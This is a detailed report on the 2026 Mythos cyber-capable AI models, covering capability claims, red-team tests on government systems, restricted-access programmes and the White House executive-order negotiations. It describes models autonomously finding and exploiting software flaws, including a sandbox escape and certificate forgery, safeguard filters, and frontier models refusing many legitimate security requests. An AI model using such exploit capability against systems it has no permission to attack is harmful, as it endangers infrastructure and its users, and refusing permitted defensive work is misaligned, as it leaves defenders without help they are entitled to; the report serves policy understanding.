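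In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. These rates amount to growth of about 2.8 times and almost six times a year, respectively. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster rate. The institute did not know whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

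Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview several times, most recently with Mythos 5.2 in November. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these findings had prompted a government warning issued that week (Raw Story, *'Take this seriously'*, 2026). April's scores explain why officials became alarmed that spring, but the best models could do far more by the end of the year.

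### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most dramatic claim about Mythos. He made it on 11 June at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) hearing, while arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before release. Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

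Warner's position gives him access to secret briefings, so he may well have heard something close to this from Rudd. But he was repeating someone else's account of a technical test, in support of a policy he wanted. The Economist quoted him in an article about the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, and some social media users then turned the quotation into a story that AI had hacked the NSA.

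Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained that Warner was describing a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, and not a break-in by an outsider. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said the line should not be taken literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Joshi later reported that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, who had spoken of hours rather than weeks, but about testing the security of internal networks.

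*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported on 23 June that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems together through Project Glasswing. An official who spoke anonymously confirmed the test and said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The official did not confirm that Mythos had broken into the systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

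According to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's account, and nobody had disclosed which systems were involved or how far any intrusion went. The public also doesn't know how many systems the testers tried, whether they started inside the networks, how much they helped the model, or how an older model would have done in the same exercise. The starting point matters because classified networks rely heavily on being cut off from the internet, and a tester who starts inside doesn't have to get past that protection.

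A test on real government networks could show how the model does against systems that people have tried hard to secure, which the British simulations did not establish. Officials who have read the full results may have good reason to be worried. The public evidence is enough to conclude that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in sensitive systems, but not to support the words "almost all" or "broke into".

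### The case that Anthropic overstated the capability

Sceptics had begun testing Anthropic's claims in April. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models that anyone can download. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. AISLE accepted that results of the kind Anthropic described were real, but disputed that a single model had changed everything.

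The test was popular with critics. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus among those who quoted it, but also points out that the small models received a lot of help. AISLE told them which code to examine, described the vulnerability and hinted at the type of mistake to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had started with a whole program and a general request.

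The small models also reported flaws that didn't exist. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that AISLE's models found the real flaw in all 18 trials that contained one, but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 trials that did not. That error rate would be a severe problem in a real search. If only one of a program's 1,000 functions had a serious flaw, a model that caught it but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 667 reports, 666 of them wrong.

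AISLE answered this objection with a fuller experiment. *System Over Model* argued that the software organising the search matters more than the model inside it. AISLE tested its scanner with six models, checking whether they detected known flaws and reported nothing once the code had been patched. It reported that some very small models did surprisingly well. It also reproduced the FreeBSD discovery with a small OpenAI model for under $100.

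An outside researcher, clearbluejar, then tried the same scanner with two downloadable models on the whole FreeBSD subsystem that contained the flaw, about 50 files. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reported that both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, and that a second run found it. But the scanner let through so many false alarms that they buried the real flaw. The researcher then worked on the scanner rather than replacing the models, which fits AISLE's argument that the surrounding system matters. All these experiments began with a flaw that Anthropic had already made public, so the testers knew where to look and when they had succeeded.

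Finding new flaws is a fairer test, and AISLE has done that too. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Stanislav Fort, who works for AISLE, counted entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three during one FreeBSD release cycle. For OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE was credited with five in April 2026 and Anthropic with one, which AISLE said it had reported 63 days earlier. Fort chose the comparisons, and the tally leaves out flaws Anthropic had found but not yet disclosed. It also doesn't measure the ability to write exploits. It is still good evidence that a well-designed system can compete with Mythos at finding flaws.

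In June, more than 100 security experts and executives, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, made a similar point in a letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to the same Associated Press story that quoted the anonymous official. Many said they regularly used other models for security work. They based their professional judgement on daily use rather than a controlled comparison, and they wanted their access back.

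This contradicts the central finding of Carlini and colleagues less than it first appears to. They had said that public models were very good at finding vulnerabilities and advised companies to start using them at once. They stressed the improvement in writing exploits without human help, which AISLE's detection tests did not measure.

The complaint about laboratory conditions also applies to the Firefox test, which had no sandbox, and to the British networks, which had no defenders. Carlini and colleagues anticipated it, saying that the model had also written exploits against fully protected software, including one that escaped a browser's sandbox. But they could not publish those exploits while the flaws remained unpatched, so their strongest evidence was the hardest to check. The FreeBSD exploit remained the best publicly documented case, although FreeBSD had been an easy target.

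If AISLE is right, attackers can already get much of the same help from models they can download and run themselves, so governments have more to worry about, and keeping Mythos from the public would protect less software than Anthropic hoped. If the gap in writing exploits was as large as Anthropic measured, withholding the model gave defenders some time, but probably not much, because GPT-5.5 also exceeded the British institute's forecasts within weeks.

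## How developers restricted access to cyber-capable models: April to August 2026

OpenAI began limiting who could use its models for security work on 5 February 2026, when it started Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both companies run restricted access programmes, which give a cyber-capable model only to vetted organisations or people. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and chose which organisations could use it, while OpenAI released its general models to everyone with safeguards on and loosened the safeguards for users who proved their identity.

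### How a restricted access programme works

Developers first decide who gets access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. OpenAI also accepts individuals. Under OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individuals verify their identity online, companies ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team, and researchers who want more permissive models apply to an invitation-only scheme.

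Checking a user's identity is fairly easy. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), individuals send a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes. Checking purpose is much harder, because an ID doesn't show whether its owner has permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI's rules limit approved users to systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, but the company mostly has to trust them to comply.

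Once a developer approves a user, it loosens some safeguards. Training makes the model decline certain requests, and separate filters can block a request, slow it down or pass it to a fallback model. Approval mainly affects the filters. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the standard tier that OpenAI introduced in August had no such filters. But on its help page that month, OpenAI said only that approval reduced some blocks and that the model could still refuse. For its top tier, OpenAI trains separate models that refuse less. In May it listed work that was off limits even in this tier, including stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

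The developer then monitors approved users, who give up some privacy as a result. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer keeps no copy of their requests. OpenAI warned in April that such customers might face limits on its most permissive models. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The espionage campaign of 2025 is a good argument for keeping records, since each request looked harmless and only the sustained activity exposed the group.

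Monitoring must also cover stolen accounts, because whoever takes over an approved researcher's account gets that researcher's permissions. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported that by 1 September individual members would have to start logging in with a passkey (a cryptographic login that replaces a password) stored on a physical device, or return to ordinary access. OpenAI later moved the deadline to 1 October.

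Approved users who find a flaw in someone else's software are expected to tell the maintainer privately. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. For example, if a researcher found a flaw on 1 May and the maintainer patched it on 20 May, the details could appear around 4 July instead of 30 July. The delay after the patch gives the software's users time to install it before attackers learn what it fixed.

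A developer can withdraw access by changing an account setting. In OpenAI's programme, for example, an individual can lose approval for turning off the required account security or no longer having an eligible paid plan. The user keeps the ordinary models and has to reapply for the restricted ones. A developer can't withdraw access to a model that people have downloaded, so these programmes only work while the developer keeps the weights on its own or its cloud partners' servers.

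### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners at the programme's launch: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could search their own code and open-source code.

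Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits are worth less to participants than the $100 million figure might suggest, because Anthropic sets the price of its own product. It also gave open-source security groups $4 million in cash, which maintainers could use to pay people.

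Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days and did so after 45. In its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

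The 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla found in Firefox with the newer model were over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of the browser. The two searches covered different versions and may have differed in effort, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a similar search with Opus 4.6 would have missed most of the 271.

Separately, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. This is the part of the programme with the most detailed figures, and they get smaller at every stage:

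| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported, by its own rating | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by outside firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unassessed | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 91 percent of the assessed flaws were real, a low false-alarm rate for an automated search. Only 62 percent were as severe as the model had rated them, close to the 60 percent figure that maintainers had given Patrick Garrity. Anthropic applied the 62 percent share to all 6,202 and expected to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code.

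One of the vulnerabilities was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine sites, so a fake bank page would have looked real. The maintainers have patched the flaw.

Anthropic's confidentiality terms at first restricted what members of the programme could tell others, so a company outside it might not have heard about a technique or a type of flaw that its competitors already knew to look for. Anthropic later let members share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. By then the members included the Pentagon, which was still defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

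On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not specify in the announcement.

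### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI criticised the idea of a hand-picked group without naming Anthropic. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and said it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

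It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. The model could also examine compiled software, the form in which companies ship most programs, without the source code. An analyst might use this ability to find out what a suspicious file does, and an attacker might use it to look for flaws in a product whose source code is secret.

OpenAI's approach to this model was closer to Anthropic's than its language suggested. It first gave access to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and Willison noted that getting its best security tools still required a separate application through a Google form. The first participants OpenAI named, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were 17 companies, including eight large financial firms such as Citi and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and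 Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

The programme changed quickly after that. In early May OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. On 12 May it unveiled Daybreak, which DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* described as an attempt to catch flaws earlier, while developers are still writing the software. By August, Daybreak had become the name for the whole scheme, and OpenAI divided access into two tiers:

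- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards. They can use it to review code, analyse malware, respond to break-ins and check that patches work.
- Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people who need to prove that an exploit works or test a client's defences. It requires separate approval.

OpenAI also began supplying its models through security companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. A hospital, for example, can hire a partner to test its systems, but only the partner uses the model directly. The partner and the hospital agree on which systems to test, and the partner reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. This leaves OpenAI with far fewer users to check, but it depends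 on the partner to check the customer.

The two programmes compared as follows during these months.

| | Anthropic: Project Glasswing | OpenAI: Trusted Access and Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Selected organisations, about 200 by June | Verified individuals, teams and organisations |
| What members got | Mythos Preview, which the public could not use | Public models with looser safeguards, and special cyber models for the top tier |
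| Main check | Anthropic's choice of partner, plus security requirements | Proof of identity, or a review of the whole organisation |
| Initial support | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | $10 million in credits |
| Main weakness | Few defenders covered | Identity is a poor guide to intention |

The approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic developed its Claude Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities more widely, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and the members of Project Glasswing are moving into one of them. The government also gained some influence over who got new models, beginning when Mythos 5 was restored to a set of American organisations after the June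 export order.

### Who was left out, and who was cut off

Anthropic's first eleven partners were all American. Foreign organisations joined in larger numbers in June, but a programme that favours software used by 100 million people will always reach a small bank or a town's water company late, if at all. Such organisations benefit when their suppliers fix widely used products, but the suppliers will not notice that a bank left an old login page open to the internet or that its staff made a mistake in a program they wrote.

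OpenAI's wider programme isn't available in every region, and organisations that pass its identity checks may still lack the money or staff to act on what a model finds. OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including community banks, local governments and nonprofits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. These organisations can register their interest, but registering does not yet give them access.

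Defenders who did use the models complained that they refused too many requests. Axios reported in August that many were experiencing high refusal rates across frontier models. In July, the French technology site Begeek had reported in *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) that some security researchers were leaving American models for open-source ones as a result, some of them Chinese. These researchers still get their work done, but no developer is checking for misuse, and American companies learn less about what legitimate security work looks like, which they would need to know to make their filters more accurate.

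In August, OpenAI removed access for some people it had already approved. Five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked the researchers to verify their identity again. The removals could have looked deliberate because they came in the same week as news that OpenAI had paused some of its training over security worries.

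Reapplying did not always restore access. A user in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had been approved for more than a month before losing access without warning. The user reapplied as instructed and was told that their identity could not be verified or that the account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval. Another user reported losing access on 19 August in the middle of their work. OpenAI's rules at the time did not allow a second attempt or an appeal, but the company later allowed further attempts in some cases.

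OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts, but it did not say what the issue was. The fault may have wiped out valid approvals, or it may have let in people who did not qualify, whom OpenAI removed once it noticed. The second explanation fits better with the rejections that followed, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. If it is correct, some people who had not passed the intended checks used the more permissive models for weeks.

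Whatever the cause, the episode is a problem for defenders who rely on one of these programmes. A security team that loses access to its model while responding to a break-in can't wait for a new identity check. The individual researchers whom OpenAI had deliberately included had no account manager to call, unlike large customers.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a badly configured publishing system exposed a draft post about Mythos about two weeks before Anthropic announced its programme. The leak revealed that the model existed but gave no one access to it. It was still an embarrassing and elementary mistake for a company asking to be trusted with thousands of unpatched flaws.

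### How long a head start defenders got

Both companies justified their programmes mainly as a way to give defenders a head start in repairing flaws before attackers have a model good enough to find them. To repair a flaw in time, someone has to find it, confirm it, write a patch and persuade users to install it.

Anthropic's lead over other American developers lasted about a month. On 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to recent tests. By 22 June, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 in April. The companies reported these scores separately, and the benchmark measures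 whether a model can reproduce known flaws, which is easier than breaking into a well-defended system. Still, both OpenAI models were within three points of Mythos Preview, which had beaten Opus 4.6 by 16 points.

The ordinary GPT-5.5 was available to the public with standard safeguards. From then on, OpenAI's refusals and filters were the main barrier keeping similar abilities from attackers. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had developed safeguards of this kind strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos.

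Access to open-weight models is harder to restrict because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and no developer can monitor the user or close an account. These models trail the best closed ones by some months. In February, OpenAI predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models on the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. AISLE's experiments suggest that closed models had already lost part of their lead in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, by April.

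Defenders therefore had perhaps one month before a rival caught up, and between several months and a year before anyone could run a comparable model without restrictions.

Companies that own their software seem to have made good use of early access. Mozilla fixed its 271 vulnerabilities within weeks. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle said it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These firms can assign engineers to fix a flaw and ship the fix to their customers, so even a few weeks helped.

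Open-source projects had benefited much less by late May. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, about 14 percent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the figure for flaws of every severity at 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent. Even if maintainers patched all 75 serious flaws after the April announcement, they averaged fewer than two a day. At that pace, patching the 3,900 that Anthropic expected would take more than six years.

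The pace was likely to improve, because many of the reports were recent and the 90 days had not run out. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. It said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but so few had been patched that the average probably reflects the quickest repairs. Maintainers were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had also confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone.

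One way to speed this up is to check flaws and write patches before approaching maintainers, as OpenAI did with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI lists 1,885 findings across 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. The accepted patches equal about a quarter of the findings, well above Anthropic's early rate, though OpenAI's count is more recent and does not separate serious flaws from minor ones. Maintainers accepted about 70 percent of the patches, which suggests that they are more likely to act on a finished patch than on a report alone. Users still have to install an accepted patch before it protects them.

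New models kept finding vulnerabilities for maintainers to fix. SecurityBrief UK reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 in the core of one well-known operating system that let a user with limited rights gain more control. OpenAI said it was working with maintainers to fix them. The backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities continued to grow in the autumn.

One of Anthropic's own results weakens the case for relying on restricted access. In three weeks, customers of its product Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said they were this fast mostly because they were repairing their own code. The result shows that many defenders can fix a great deal with a generally available model, without joining a restricted programme, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 could have found the most difficult flaws.

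The early evidence therefore supports a short delay before general release, if the people with early access can patch quickly and distribute the patches. It gives less support to a long restriction. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities. At the time, Project Glasswing had about 200 members.

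## How officials reacted, and how the executive order was written: April to June 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the Trump administration had spent more than a year removing rules on AI companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on beating China and speeding up AI development. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed orders to promote exports of American AI and help companies build data centres, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025). In another order, he threatened states that passed AI rules the administration didn't want.

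Trump signed the June order eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, contrasted it with his earlier AI orders, none of which had given the federal government a role in assessing how advanced models could affect security. Officials and company leaders negotiated the order in private. Trump and a few others explained themselves on the record, and several news outlets obtained a draft, but most accounts of who persuaded whom come from anonymous sources.

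### The warning to the banks

About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report cited in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms took part.

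Vance had championed deregulation, but a White House briefing on Mythos reportedly alarmed him. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call, possibly a second one, on which he told executives, "We all need to work together on this."

On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they called in the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, which makes the short notice weaker evidence of panic.

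Unnamed people familiar with the meeting said that Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Bloomberg later reported that the two men also urged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting and its subject on Fox News and said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. It had briefed officials beforehand, so both accounts may be partly true, but no published agreement supports Hassett's.

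Regulators worry more about banks than about most other companies because one flaw can affect many banks at once. If thirty banks use the same program to exchange files with customers, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try all thirty that night. Banks also rely on money coming in from other banks to make their own payments. If several stopped paying on the same afternoon, banks that nobody had attacked could run short of cash and have to sell assets quickly at low prices.

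The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) made the same argument a month after the meeting. It also gave two reasons why the danger was not yet at its worst: few people had access to such models, and the specialised software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source code because outsiders can't read it. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly.

None of the examples Anthropic had published involved a flaw in a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser exploit that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) advised the law firm's clients to patch faster, check their suppliers, limit access and watch for intruders, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

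Canadian officials discussed Mythos with banks on 10 April, a finance ministry spokesperson confirmed to Reuters. A group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April and concluded that Britain's financial industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Three weeks later the Bank, the British Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority were less reassuring in a joint statement that the FCA published. They judged that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost. They told firms to fix flaws faster but added no new requirements. The Bank's governor also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, and Anthropic agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

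### Agencies that wanted Mythos

While officials warned others about Mythos, several federal agencies wanted to use it. The Treasury hoped to use it to find flaws in its own software. The Energy Department, which helps protect the electricity grid, could use it to look for weak points at power companies before attackers found them. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic made this awkward, but a court had suspended the government-wide ban in March, so civilian agencies could still do business with the company.

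In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), two unnamed administration officials described the split. One said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models, because an agency worried about a Chinese attack on the grid had no stake in a dispute over military use. The other agreed that the government had to evaluate such models but accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to win friends in government. Both may be right, since Anthropic's warnings helped it politically and the agencies had their own reasons to want the model.

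On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), emailed technology and security chiefs at the Cabinet departments with the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He wrote that OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, was working on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". A Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, lists the departments of Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State among the recipients.

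Barbaccia promised more information in the coming weeks, but not access. Three days later, an OMB spokesperson denied that the office was giving agencies access to anything or had begun a policy process, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). The email and the denial are compatible if OMB was preparing for a decision that nobody had yet made.

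On 19 April Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The agency did not have to wait for OMB. One of the sources said that others in the Defense Department were using the model too, while the department's lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. The sources did not know what the NSA was doing with the model. Other organisations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws, and the later test on classified systems fits that pattern. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, and it could have used the model to look for flaws in those.

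Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 17 April. Both sides called the talks productive, and sources expected the next steps to concern agencies other than the Pentagon. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get round the designation and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

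At the same time, the White House tried to limit who else got Mythos. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cited press reports that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access, on national security grounds. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model and noted that OpenAI had not faced the same scrutiny over GPT-5.5. TheWrap described it as a request to pause, which is probably more accurate, since the government had no formal process for approving members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced its 150 new members on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order.

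### New testing agreements

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities. The new agreements brought the total to five leading developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

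Developers often gave the testers versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A test of the ordinary version mainly shows how often the model refuses. With the safeguards off, testers can learn what the model could do for someone who had stolen the weights or found a jailbreak. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

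Kahn pointed out that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to secret intelligence or the most advanced hacking methods. The provision for classified testing partly addressed this objection. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, wanted to keep leading the evaluation of models, but the intelligence agencies wanted that role too, and Bessent was already running much of the response to Mythos from the Treasury. The dispute continued while the White House drafted the executive order.

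### The 90-day draft

The New York Times reported on 4 May that the White House was considering an order under which the government would review AI models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) called this a sharp reversal. The options included a formal government review, but some officials preferred to give the government early access to models without the power to block their release. White House staff had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

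Two days later Hassett said publicly that future models might go through a process to prove them safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. The comparison alarmed the industry because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. Wiles rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

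Unnamed officials told Politico that Trump's advisers had split into three camps, according to a summary by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March but still had influence with Trump, wanted as little intervention as possible. Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, because he feared that foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. This didn't contradict his decision to punish Anthropic for limiting the military's use of its models, because the limits he now wanted were on everyone else's use. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily.

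The draft followed Wiles and Bessent's approach. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 90 days, so that agencies could test them and prepare defences. Most outlets described this as 90 days before public release, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the draft as counting back from release to "other trusted partners", which could come earlier. The draft also ruled out using its section on this access to create mandatory licensing.

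A 90-day wait would matter to a company that releases a major model every few months, because a competitor that had not volunteered might already be selling a better one by the end of it. Leading AI companies wanted a period as short as 14 days, according to CNN reporting cited by Tech Jack Solutions (2026). In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), an industry source worried that the arrangement might stop companies from sharing an unreleased model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. The source also asked why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually did.

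Anthropic and OpenAI nonetheless favoured the draft. They already gave models to CAISI before release and limited access to their strongest cyber tools, so a voluntary review would have changed less for them than for some of their rivals.

### The cancelled signing

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May. Some were on their way to Washington when Trump told reporters that he had postponed it. He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it "could have been a blocker" for an industry that benefits the economy.

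Sacks seems to have done the most to change Trump's mind. The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), relies mainly on unnamed officials and other people familiar with the conversations. One official said that Sacks had been briefed that week and had told the drafters he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter period. He then warned Trump that companies would in practice need the government's approval, whatever the order called it.

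The roles of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta are less certain. Axios reported that both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before he announced the postponement. One of the Post's sources said the calls took place on Thursday afternoon, after the announcement but before Trump told his staff that the order could not go ahead. Musk wrote that he had talked to Trump after the decision and "didn't know what was in the order". If the Post's source and Musk are right, the two men may have reinforced a decision that Trump had already made with Sacks. xAI had signed its own testing agreement with CAISI two weeks earlier.

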